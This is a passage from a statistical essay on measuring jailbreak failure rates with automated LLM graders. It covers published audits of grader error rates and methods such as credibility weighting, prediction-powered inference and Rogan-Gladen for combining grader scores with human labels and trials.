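*Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026) shows the same thing in a real audit and gives the full table of results. Its question-answering grader agreed with human labels on 50 of 60 answers, with a kappa of 0.645. All ten errors were correct answers that the grader marked wrong, so it rated 27% of the answers correct, compared with 43% under the human labels.

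Agreement also depends on how common failures are in the audit set. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that a GPT-4 grader from 2023 agreed with expert labels on 92 of 100 replies, with a false-positive rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 13.2%. Those figures imply that the set contained 38 failures, and that the grader missed five of them and wrongly flagged three other replies. It therefore flagged 36% of replies, slightly below the true 38%. With the same error rates and a true failure rate of 5%, the grader would flag about 9% of replies, nearly twice the true rate, even though its agreement with the experts would rise to 95%.

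A large number of scores can also make an agreement check look stronger than it is. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared their graders with three human annotators on 1,600 scores, and agreement between grader and human matched or exceeded agreement between humans. But those scores came from only 80 samples, each scored on 20 safety principles. Severe failures were rare in their data, so the 80 samples may include very few of them.

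Agreement scores are more useful for checking the labellers. If two people using the same guide often disagree, the rule is probably too vague. Kappa can be unreliable, though, when nearly every label is the same. Gao's two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 replies, but every reply counted as harmful once the disputes were settled, so Gao reported the raw agreement and left out kappa.

### What published audits have found

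Wan and colleagues ran the most informative of these audits for failures at realistic rates. They attacked Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 520 harmful requests each. One author then labelled all 1,040 replies with the graders' verdicts hidden, under a criterion fixed in advance. Because the audit covers every reply, it needs no weights. The author counted 48 failures, which is 4.2% of the replies from Llama 2 and 5.0% of those from Llama 3. The eight graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7% for the individual models. Pooling the two models gives these results, with a human rate of 4.6%:

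| Grader | Missed (of 48) | False flags (of 992) | Kappa | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, binary, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.79 | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, binary | 10 | 12 | 0.76 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 0.71 | 6.3% |
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o, scale | 16 | 16 | 0.65 | 4.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 | 3.2% |
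| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.21 | 5.6% |

Two graders have a kappa of 0.65, but one matches the human rate exactly and the other falls well below it. OpenAI Moderation has by far the worst kappa, yet its pooled rate is closer to the human rate than that of Llama Guard 3, which has the second-best kappa. This is accidental, because OpenAI Moderation's false positives offset its misses. It flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs, and 23 of its 35 misses were misinformation, for which it had no category.

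Such accidents don't carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 2 a rate of 3.5% and Llama 3 a rate of 7.7%, whereas the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%. The two graders rank the models in opposite order, and researchers who used either one alone could have reported a clear difference between the models, although the human labels show little.

These findings concern old target models, from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o. The labels also come from one person, and Wan and colleagues treat them as an explicit reference point rather than ground truth.

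Gao's audit uses 596 replies from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier, with the majority vote of three annotators as the label. About 270 of them, or 45%, are failures. Gao published precision, sensitivity (under its other name, recall) and accuracy for four graders, and the flag rates follow from those figures:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Precision | Flag rate | Flag rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
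| HarmBench classifier | 0.97 | 0.84 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.65 | 0.81 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.94 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.06 | 0.89 | 3% | 3% |

The last column applies Gao's recommended correction, which multiplies the flag rate by the precision. The product is the share of replies that are both failures and flagged, which equals the true failure rate times the sensitivity. The correction therefore works for the HarmBench classifier, which misses almost no failures here, but barely helps the Qwen graders. Gao acknowledges that it cannot fix low sensitivity. The graders are small open models, all several generations old, and Gao did not tune the prompts for the three general-purpose ones, so the very low sensitivities are weak evidence of what a current frontier model would achieve.

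Newer graders still miss failures. In mid-2026, Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini with detailed rubrics to grade frontier models, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures in their sample. This may be partly because a reply had to pass three separate checks to count as a failure, a rule that also kept false flags down to 2.3%.

Several audits of the HarmBench classifier found very different error rates. Its sensitivity was 0.97 for Gao and 0.56 for Wan and colleagues, and Biroli's weighted labels imply about 0.06. Its false-positive rate was about 16% for Gao and 0.6% for Wan and colleagues. In *JailbreakBench* (2024) it was 26.8%, largely because the classifier wrongly flagged many of the 100 harmless examples in the test set. The audits also differed in method, since Biroli counted even partial or degraded help as harmful and Gao used the data that the classifier's developers had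 built to validate it. An evaluator should therefore measure a grader's error rates on transcripts from the test at hand rather than take them from another paper.

Some audits replace most of the human labels with a second grader. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source tool that runs attacks on a model and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules. They tested three models on 25 categories of attack. In 22 of the categories, Garak's graders and a grader built on Grok 4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies. Across those 22, Garak's graders were 72% accurate and the Grok grader was 89% accurate.

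Both accuracies measure agreement with a third model, GPT-5.2, rather than with people. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against one person's labels on 200 replies and found 93% agreement. If that rate holds for all the replies, the Grok grader could agree with people on 82% to 96% of them, depending on how many of its disagreements with GPT-5.2 are on replies that GPT-5.2 got wrong. The range for Garak's graders is 65% to 79%. The Grok grader is probably better, but the uncertainty in its error rates is much larger than the sampling error. This audit is more current than the other two because most of its models are from 2025.

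### From the table to the bias for one model

For a single model, the grader's bias is its flag rate minus the true failure rate. Correct flags count towards both rates and cancel out, which leaves the false flags minus the misses, as shares of all transcripts. With separate samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts, the estimate is

bias = F × (share of flagged that are not failures) − (1 − F) × (share of unflagged that are failures)

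where F is the flag rate over the whole run. In the example audit this gives 0.0875 × 0.545 − 0.9125 × 0.010, or 3.9 percentage points. The value built into the example is 3.75.

The two samples are independent, so their variances add. Write u for the share of non-failures among the n₁ labelled flagged transcripts and v for the share of failures among the n₀ labelled unflagged ones:

standard error = √[F² × u(1 − u)/n₁ + (1 − F)² × v(1 − v)/n₀]

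The standard error here is about 0.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 5.3 points. The grader clearly overstates this model's failure rate, but the audit is too imprecise to show whether the excess is three points or five. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the unflagged transcripts. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audit of database queries, where three-quarters of the variance came from the group that no earlier check had examined.

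If the audit set is a plain random sample of n transcripts, the arithmetic is simpler:

bias = (false flags − misses) / n

standard error = √[((false flags + misses)/n − bias²) / n]

GPT-5.2 made 10 false flags and 4 misses on the 200 replies that Erez and colleagues checked. Its estimated bias is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it may not overstate the failure rate. Llama Guard 3 made 20 false flags and 3 misses on the 1,040 replies from Wan and colleagues, which gives an estimated bias of 1.6 points with a standard error of about 0.5.

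Both formulas assume that the transcripts are independent, so the standard error will be too small if many of them are replies to the same prompt. The formula for separate samples also fails when the labellers find no failures among the unflagged transcripts, because it then assigns that group no uncertainty. Zero failures in 200 transcripts is compatible with a true share of up to 1.8%, which in the example run would be about 170 missed failures, enough to lower the bias by 1.7 points. When the labellers find no failures in that group, the evaluator should report an exact interval for it or label more of it.

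## How many human trials the grader is worth

An audit measures a grader's bias on one model, but a developer usually needs a failure rate for a new model, and the grader may make different mistakes there. Suppose an evaluator has audited the grader on several earlier models. For the new model, the evaluator has the grader's score on thousands of transcripts and a small number of fresh human trials, but no human labels on the graded transcripts. (Such labels would measure the grader's error on this model directly, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that a correction based on them needs only a random sample and good labels, not an unbiased grader.)

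Without those labels, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the grader's score relative to the human trials. It helps to express that weight as an equivalent sample size, n₀, which is the number of human trials that would estimate the failure rate as precisely as the grader's score does.

### Deriving the weight

The grader's score for the new model has four parts:

grader score = θ + b + e + sampling noise

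Here b is the grader's average bias across models, and e is how much its bias on this model differs from that average. Across models, e averages zero and has variance τ². For any one model, e is fixed, so scoring more transcripts doesn't reduce it.

The human rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, n. Its average is θ and its variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. The evaluator gives the grader weight w and the human trials the rest:

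combined estimate = w × grader score + (1 − w) × human rate

The error of this estimate is w times the grader's error plus (1 − w) times the human error. Squaring it produces a term for each source and a cross term. If the two errors are independent, the cross term averages zero, which leaves

mean squared error = w² × G + (1 − w)² × H

where G = b² + τ² + sampling variance, and H = θ(1 − θ)/n. To find the best weight, set the slope with respect to w to zero:

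2wG − 2(1 − w)H = 0, so w = H / (G + H)

The last step is to express G in human trials. A set of n₀ trials has variance θ(1 − θ)/n₀, and setting that equal to G gives

n₀ = θ(1 − θ) / (b² + τ² + sampling variance)

Substituting θ(1 − θ)/n₀ for G simplifies both results:

grader weight = n₀ / (n₀ + n)

mean squared error = θ(1 − θ) / (n₀ + n)

The combined estimate is therefore as precise as n₀ + n human trials. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) gives the same weight in a more general form, with medical studies as the main example. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) derives it for companies that want to reuse old product experiments. The paper also proves that the combination beats the unbiased source alone for any finite bias, which here means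 that n₀ is always above zero. But the proof assumes that the evaluator knows the biases and variances, and most of the practical difficulty is in estimating them.

This derivation averages over new models as well as fresh samples, so the result describes how well the rule does across many models like the audited ones. The rule can do much worse on a particular model, especially one from a family on which the grader makes different errors.

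### A grader worth 37 trials

Take a true failure rate of 5%, an average bias of 2 percentage points and a between-model standard deviation, τ, of 3 points. Then θ(1 − θ) is 0.0475 and b² + τ² is 0.0004 + 0.0009 = 0.0013, so

n₀ = 0.0475 / 0.0013 ≈ 37

This leaves out the grader's sampling variance, which hardly matters after the first thousand transcripts. The grader is worth 24 human trials with 100 graded transcripts, 35 with 1,000, and at most 37 with any number.

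If the evaluator knows that the average bias is 2 points, subtracting it from the score leaves only τ². The grader is then worth about 53 human trials (0.0475 / 0.0009). With 200 human trials, its weight is 53 / 253, or about 0.21. Adding the grader reduces the typical error from 1.54 points to 1.37. Achieving the same modest gain with human trials alone would take about 53 more.

The value of the same grader changes a great deal with the failure rate:

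| True failure rate | n₀ with b = 2, τ = 3 | n₀ with b subtracted, τ = 3 | n₀ with b subtracted, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.6 | 11 | 99 |
| 5% | 37 | 53 | 475 |
| 20% | 123 | 178 | 1,600 |

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the grader with its bias left in is worth less than one human trial, because its estimate is typically off by more than 3 percentage points. With 200 human trials, the most likely result is no failures, and an estimate of zero is off by only 0.1 points. To be worth 200 trials at this failure rate, a grader would need a typical error of 0.22 points.

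I expect τ to be smaller for models that almost never fail, because the grader's error on those models comes almost entirely from false flags. A grader could reach 0.22 points if its specificity were near 0.999 on every model, but not if its specificity ranged from 0.93 to 0.99.

### When the weight or the assumptions are off

The combination still helps when the weight w is moderately wrong. Its mean squared error is a parabola in w, so it is lower than that of the human trials alone at any weight between zero and twice the best one. In the example, the upper limit is about 0.42.

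Underestimating τ does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose τ is really 3 points. If the evaluator assumes 1 point, the formula counts the grader as 475 human trials and gives it a weight of 0.70, and the typical error rises to 2.2 points, compared with 1.54 points for the human trials alone. If the evaluator assumes 6 points, the weight falls to 0.06 and the typical error is 1.46 points, still slightly better than ignoring the grader. An evaluator who is unsure of τ should therefore choose a value on the high side.

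The formula should use the effective number of human trials. For the ten testers whose 200 trials counted as about 69, this raises the grader's weight from 0.21 to 0.43.

Independence can fail too, because some replies mislead the labellers and the grader alike. Oberst and colleagues include this possibility by putting the covariance, c, of the two errors into the weight:

w = (H − c) / (G + H − 2c)

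If the two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the grader's weight in the example drops from 0.21 to 0.11, and the grader adds the equivalent of 10 trials instead of 53. At a correlation of about 0.51, it adds nothing. Evaluators can rarely measure this correlation, which is another reason to favor a lower weight.

### Estimating the bias and its spread from earlier audits

Each audit of an earlier model gives a gap (the flag rate minus the true failure rate) and its standard error. With K audited models, the natural estimate of b is the average gap.

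The variance of the gaps is too large to serve as an estimate of τ². Even if the grader had exactly the same bias on every model, the gaps would differ because each audit uses a limited number of labels. The evaluator has to subtract that noise:

τ² ≈ variance of the K gaps − average squared standard error

Suppose audits of six models find gaps of 6, 5, 3, 0, 0 and −2 points, each with a standard error of 1 point. The average gap is 2 points, and the sample variance (with divisor K − 1) is 10. Subtracting 1 for audit noise leaves 9, so τ is the square root of 9, or 3 points.

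The estimate of b has an error of its own, which carries over to the new model when the evaluator subtracts it. The variance of an average of K gaps is their variance divided by K, so

error variance for a new model = τ² + (variance of the gaps) / K

When audit noise is small, this is about τ² × (1 + 1/K). In the example it is 9 + 10/6, or about 10.7, so n₀ is 45. It would be 53, as calculated earlier, only if b were known exactly.

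With so few audits, subtracting the average gap barely helps. The square of the average gap, 4, overstates b² because it includes the noise in the average, and removing that noise leaves 2.3. Without subtraction, the error variance is about 9 + 2.3 = 11.3, which makes the grader worth 42 trials, and subtraction adds about three more. With two audits and the same spread, subtraction would probably make the estimate worse.

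Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, avoid the decision by assuming that the biases are centred on zero and estimating a single variance for them. They average the squared gaps and subtract the sampling noise, so the estimate includes both b² and τ². For the six audits, the average squared gap is 12.3, and subtracting 1 gives the same 11.3.

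All these figures are much less certain than they look. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, six audits with a variance of 10 are compatible with a τ anywhere from 1.7 to 7.7 points, so the grader could be worth anywhere from 8 to 164 trials. Twenty audits with the same variance would narrow that range to between 23 and 99 trials. Labelling more transcripts per model wouldn't help much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having audited so few models.

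The subtraction can also produce a negative number. If each of the six audits had a standard error of 4 points, the estimate of τ² would be 10 − 16 = −6. In *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, Dean describes the same problem in insurance data and concludes that the method can't be used when it occurs. Rosenman and colleagues set negative values to zero. Doing this for a grader would be reckless, because if τ is zero, only sampling noise limits how many human trials a bias-corrected score is worth, and that number could be in the thousands. A negative estimate means the audits are too noisy to show how much the bias varies, so the evaluator should assume a cautious value for τ or enlarge the audits.

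Real gaps can vary about as much as those in the example. When Wan and colleagues audited two Llama models, the HarmBench classifier overstated one failure rate by 0.2 points and understated the other by 3.1. After allowing for audit noise, this suggests a τ of about 2 points, although two models are too few to estimate it reliably.

*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) covers more models, but on essay answers to a professional finance exam. A certified human grader gave on average 5.6 points more than the automated grader, which was prompted to be strict. But the automated grader scored three models higher than the human did, including o4-mini by 3.3 points. Adding 5.6 points to every automated score would have corrected the average but left o4-mini overrated by 8.9 points.

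Gaps vary partly because models fail at different rates, even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The example grader's gap is zero for a model that fails 20% of the time and 3.75 percentage points for one that fails 5% of the time. If the audited models fail much more often than the new one, their average gap will be the wrong number to subtract. The evaluator should choose audited models with failure rates close to the one expected, or carry over the sensitivity and specificity instead of the gap.

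### The same rule as a Beta prior

Evaluators can also do the calculation by treating the grader's corrected score as the result of n₀ imaginary human trials, called pseudo-trials, and adding these to the real ones. Some will find this method easier to explain.

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the new model's transcripts. Subtracting the average bias of 2 points gives 6%. With n₀ = 53, this counts as 3.2 failures in 53 pseudo-trials. The human red-teamers then find 4 failures in 200 real trials, a rate of 2%. Together that makes 7.2 failures in 253 trials:

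(3.2 + 4) / (53 + 200) ≈ 2.8%

In Bayesian terms, the pseudo-trials are a Beta prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about θ before seeing the human results. Its two parameters are the numbers of imaginary failures and non-failures, here 3.2 and 49.8. The evaluator then adds the real failures to the first and the real non-failures to the second. Dean shows that the Bayesian estimate equals the weighted average in this case.

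The combined Beta distribution puts θ between about 1.2% and 5.2% with 95% probability, compared with an exact interval of 0.5% to 5.0% for the human trials alone. Most of the change is at the lower end, because the grader's higher reading makes very low failure rates less plausible.

n₀ depends on θ, which the evaluator is trying to estimate, so the calculation above used the 5% that the evaluator expected beforehand. A prior with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of exactly 3 percentage points gives 62 pseudo-trials and an estimate of 2.9%. Such differences are small compared with the width of the interval.

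The evaluator should choose the value of θ used to calculate n₀ before seeing the human results. In this example, putting the combined estimate back into the formula for n₀ and repeating until the answer settles gives 2.5%, which looks harmless. But if the 200 trials had found no failures, each round would lower both the estimate and n₀ until the estimate reached zero and the grader's reading of 6% had no influence. With n₀ fixed at 53, the estimate would be about 1.3%.

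The evaluator should also check that the two readings are compatible before combining them. In the example they differ by 4 points, which is unremarkable because the expected standard deviation of the difference is √(τ² + H), or about 3.4 points. A gap of 10 points would suggest that the new model doesn't resemble the audited ones, and the evaluator should investigate before averaging the readings.

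### Precedents in insurance, the census and polling

Actuaries worked out this rule decades ago. An insurer that sets a driver's premium has a few years of that driver's claims, which are relevant but noisy, and the average for similar drivers, which is precise but may not fit this one. Bühlmann (1967), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, asked how to set rates without assuming that everyone in a class has the same risk. The resulting method, known as Bühlmann credibility, gives the driver's own record a weight of

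Z = n / (n + K)

where n is the number of years observed. This K has nothing to do with the number of audited models. It is the variance of one year's claims for a typical driver, divided by the variance of the drivers' true average claims. The parts match up as follows:

| Insurance | Safety testing |
|---|---|
| The driver's own claims | The human trials |
| The average for the class | The grader's corrected score |
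| Variance of one year's claims | θ(1 − θ) |
| Variance of true averages within the class | τ² |
| K | n₀ |

Insurers also have an older rule, which Dean calls limited fluctuation credibility. It sets the number of claims needed to treat the driver's own record as reliable by itself. A record needs about 1,082 claims to have a 90% probability of being within 5% of the expected number, and a smaller record gets a weight equal to the square root of its share of that number. Treating failures as claims, the rule would give 200 human trials with 10 failures a weight of about 0.10, compared with 0.79 under the Bühlmann formula. The rule doesn't account for the grader's accuracy, so it would give a terrible grader the same 90% of the weight as an excellent one.

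In a follow-up paper, also called *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann defined the aim as minimising the squared difference between each premium and the correct one, summed over the whole portfolio. This corresponds to averaging over new models. He recommended informed judgment when an insurer lacks the data to estimate how much its customers differ. He argued that decisions in uncertain cases turn out better when people state their subjective beliefs than when they refuse to judge. An evaluator with three audited models has much the same problem. Writing down a τ of 4 points with a reason is better than leaving τ out, which amounts to assuming that it is zero.

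Government statisticians use a similar method for places with too few survey respondents. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published income estimates for American places with fewer than 1,000 residents. They combined each place's small census sample with a prediction from a regression, and gave the prediction more weight where the sample was noisier. Their work became a standard model for small-area estimation. An evaluator who has audited many models could refine a safety test in a similar way, using a regression to predict the grader's gap from features such as reply length instead of applying one average to every model.

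The idea that a huge biased dataset can be no more informative than a tiny unbiased one is best known from Xiao-Li Meng's 2018 analysis of polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Meng showed that if one candidate's supporters were very slightly less likely to respond, 2.3 million responses could be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. The grader's bias comes from how it scores answers rather than from who answers, but it has the same effect.

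### Estimating the weight from the new model alone

An evaluator with no earlier audits might try to estimate the grader's bias from the new model itself, by comparing its score with the human rate. Oberst and colleagues study this approach. Their estimator puts the squared difference between the two readings in place of the squared bias:

w = H / ((grader score − human rate)² + H + sampling variance)

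The grader gets a large weight if its estimate is close to the human rate and a small one if the two are far apart. But the difference between them contains all the noise in the human rate. Oberst and colleagues point out that, for independent sources, estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating θ from the human trials alone. They also cite a classic statistical result implying that no such rule can do better than the unbiased source alone at every level of bias.

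In their simulations, when both sources had the same variance, the combination beat the unbiased source alone for biases up to about two standard errors. The largest losses came at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to increase the error but too small to detect reliably. At very large biases, the rule ignores the biased source and the loss disappears. They prove that, with independent sources and known variances, the combination's mean squared error never exceeds 2.25 times that of the unbiased source alone.

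A grader that has scored thousands of transcripts has almost no sampling variance, which changes the numbers somewhat. Applying their formula to 200 human trials at a failure rate of 5%, and treating the human rate as normally distributed, gives the results below. The last column uses the fixed weight of 0.21 from the earlier example. Each entry is the number of human trials that would be as accurate as the combined estimate:

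| Grader's error on this model (points) | Weight estimated from the new model | Fixed weight of 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 428 | 319 |
| 1.5 | 255 | 299 |
| 3.1 | 169 | 250 |
| 4.6 | 161 | 196 |
| 7.7 | 179 | 117 |

A value below 200 means the evaluator would have done better to ignore the grader. The estimated weight does very well if the grader is accurate on this model, but it falls below 200 once the grader's error reaches about 2.2 points. Its losses are limited, while those of the fixed weight keep growing with the error. Averaged over new models with a τ of 3 points, 200 human trials become equivalent to about 223 with the estimated weight and 253 with the fixed weight. The earlier audits are therefore worth about 30 human trials for each new model, provided the new models resemble the audited ones.

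A simpler rule is to pool the grader and human estimates only if they don't differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues analyse a version that gives every observation equal weight when the estimates are pooled. It protects against large biases and makes sense for experiments of similar size, but it would be a poor choice for a grader. With 10,000 graded transcripts and 200 human trials, the grader gets 98% of the weight, so if the test fails to detect a 2-point bias in the grader, the pooled estimate is biased by almost 2 points.

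The evaluator is better off when estimating several failure rates at once. Rosenman and colleagues designed their method for this situation, using it to estimate treatment effects in many groups of patients. In a safety test, the groups could be categories of attack. Suppose there are ten categories with 40 human trials each, and the average squared difference between the grader's rates and the human rates is 25 squared percentage points. At failure rates near 5%, sampling noise in the human rates contributes about 12 of the 25, and the grader's squared error contributes the other 13. The grader is then worth about 36 human trials in each category, nearly as many as the 40 that people ran.

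The full method also pulls every estimate towards zero, which reduces variance further. That is reasonable for treatment effects that may well be zero, but it would make a model look safer than the evidence supports, so an evaluator should leave that step out or pull towards the average failure rate of earlier models instead. The gain within categories also doesn't fully carry over to the overall failure rate, because averaging the ten categories would not remove an error the grader makes in all of them, such as scoring this model's style as harmful.

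## Correcting the grader with labels from the same model

When people have labelled some of the new model's own transcripts, several methods can use those labels to correct the grader's score for the whole run.

Suppose the example grader has scored 10,000 transcripts from one model and flagged 875 of them. People then label 400 transcripts drawn at random from the run. The model's true failure rate is 5%, which the evaluator doesn't know. The labels come back like this:

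| | Failures | Non-failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 356 | 360 |
| Total | 24 | 376 | 400 |

The human labels alone give a failure rate of 24/400, or 6.0%. By chance, the sample contains four more failures than the expected 20. The evaluator doesn't know this, but can see that the grader flagged 10% of the sample and only 8.75% of the whole run, which suggests that the sample has a higher failure rate than the run as a whole.

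### Four corrections on one data set

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, solves the flag-rate equation for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

In the labelled sample, the sensitivity is 20/24, or 0.833, and the specificity is 356/376, or 0.947, so J is 0.780. The estimate is (0.0875 + 0.9468 − 1) / 0.780, or 4.4%. Lee and colleagues recommend this method and give a 95% interval that allows for sampling error in the flag rate and in both error rates. Here it is 1.2% to 7.5%, wider than the interval of about 4.1% to 8.8% from the human labels alone. It is wider because the numerator is a small difference between two noisy numbers, and dividing by J enlarges its error.

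Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, subtracts the grader's average error from its flag rate, without using sensitivity or specificity. The grader flagged 40 of the 400 labeled transcripts, but there were only 24 failures, so it overestimated the failure rate by 4 percentage points. Subtracting that from the flag rate of 8.75% gives an estimated failure rate of 4.75%.

Its tuned form, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it:

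θ = human rate + λ × (flag rate of the run − flag rate of the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. For a large run, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged transcripts minus the failure rate among unflagged ones, which here is 20/40 − 4/360, or 0.489. The flag rate is 1.25 percentage points higher in the labelled sample than in the large run, and about half of flagged transcripts are failures, so the human rate is probably about 0.6 points too high. The estimate is 6.0% − 0.489 × 1.25%, or 5.4%.

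Maximum likelihood finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make all the observed counts most probable. Without further restrictions, it estimates the failure rate by taking the failure shares among flagged and unflagged transcripts in the labelled sample and weighting them by each group's share of the whole run. This gives 0.0875 × 20/40 + 0.9125 × 4/360, or 5.4% again. The same weighting corrected the audit sample.

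Shen and colleagues add limits on the grader's error rates. They start by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update on the labelled failures, and keep the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. They do the same for the false-positive rate, and then maximise the likelihood within both ranges. In the example, the sensitivity must be between 0.72 and 0.89 and the false-positive rate between 4.2% and 6.9%. The unrestricted solution, with a sensitivity of 0.81 and a false-positive rate of 4.6%, already falls within both ranges, so the estimate stays at 5.4%.

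The limits matter when the labelled sample is small or unusual. They come from the same labels that the likelihood already uses, so it isn't obvious that they should help. If they narrowed to the exact error rates in the sample, the estimate would move most of the way to Rogan-Gladen's 4.4% and take on much of that method's sampling error. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed limits, but in their experiments the limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version that groups transcripts by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by about 30% when labels were scarce. That result comes from replies by Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, graded by Llama 3.3 70B.

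The table below compares the methods without limits. The values in the last two columns come from applying formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to the example grader's true error rates, assuming a very large run. The label multiplier is the factor by which the human sample would have to grow to be equally precise on its own.

| Method | Estimate here | Standard error (points) | Label multiplier |
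|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.0% | 1.09 | 1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.4% | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| PPI | 4.75% | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| PPI++ | 5.4% | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.4% | 0.89 | 1.50 |

The plain PPI estimate is closest to 5% in this sample by chance. Over many samples, plain PPI estimates would vary more than estimates from the human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader than to use plain PPI. Plain PPI is more precise than using the human labels alone only if the best λ is above one half. In practice, this means more than about half of the grader's flags must be correct, and only 46% of the example grader's flags are.

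Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, plain PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that PPI++ and maximum likelihood both achieve the best precision any standard method can reach with the same data. The PPI++ estimate is a weighted average of the human rate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with weight ρ² on the latter, where ρ is the correlation between human labels and grader flags. In the labelled sample ρ² is 0.38, so the estimate is 0.62 × 6.0% + 0.38 × 4.4% = 5.4%. The errors in the human rate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate are uncorrelated in large samples, so their precisions add, and the multiplier of 1.50 is the sum of 1 from the human labels and 0.50 from Rogan-Gladen. The same rule set the grader's weight against human trials, but here all the evidence comes from one model.

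### What happens as the grader gets worse

That decomposition also explains how the methods behave as J falls. Here the specificity stays at 0.95 and the failure rate at 5% while the grader misses more and more failures:

| Sensitivity | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ or maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 1.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1.02 |

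When the grader's J is 0.15, Rogan-Gladen with 400 human labels is only as precise as 8 human labels used alone. Plain PPI is as precise as just over 200, because the error it subtracts is mostly noise. PPI++ lowers λ towards zero and relies almost entirely on the human labels, so even a terrible grader barely reduces its precision.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. They used 10% of the votes as labels (41 to 49 per comparison) and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 grade the rest. The graders' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ or maximum likelihood, 0.35 to 0.44 with plain PPI, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the possible range. The usual formula for the human labels alone gives a width of 0.24 to 0.26,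 so with graders this weak, even the best corrections did not narrow the interval.

Rogan-Gladen is more precise than the human labels alone only when ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues checked seven recent graders on Chatbot Arena and found that none met the equivalent condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it. The example grader's specificity would have to rise from 0.95 to about 0.98 to meet the condition at a failure rate of 5%.

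### Deriving the label multiplier

Write Y for the human label and F for the grader's flag, each 1 or 0. If the run is very large, its flag rate has almost no sampling error, and the variance of the PPI++ estimate from n labels is

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, F) + λ² × Var(F)] / n

Setting the slope with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Cov(Y, F) / Var(F). Putting that back in leaves

variance = θ(1 − θ) × (1 − ρ²) / n

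With human labels alone, we would need n / (1 − ρ²) labels to match this precision, so the label multiplier is 1 / (1 − ρ²).

To find ρ², note that a transcript is both a failure and flagged with probability θ × sensitivity. Subtracting θ × p gives the covariance, which simplifies to θ(1 − θ)J. Squaring it and dividing by the two variances gives

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [p(1 − p)]

For the example grader at a failure rate of 5%, ρ² is 0.0475 × 0.5625 / 0.0798, or 0.335, and the multiplier is 1.5. At a failure rate of 0.5%, ρ² drops to 0.055 and the multiplier to 1.06. At that rate, 100 labels combined with the grader's scores give an estimate as precise as 106 labels would alone, however many transcripts the grader scores.

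| True failure rate | Multiplier at specificity 0.95 | Multiplier at specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5% | 1.06 | 2.8 |

The sensitivity is 0.80 throughout. At a failure rate of 0.5%, raising it to 1 while keeping the specificity at 0.95 would increase the multiplier only from 1.06 to 1.10. For models that rarely fail, developers should therefore work on false flags first to make the grader more useful.

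### Multiplying labels and adding trials

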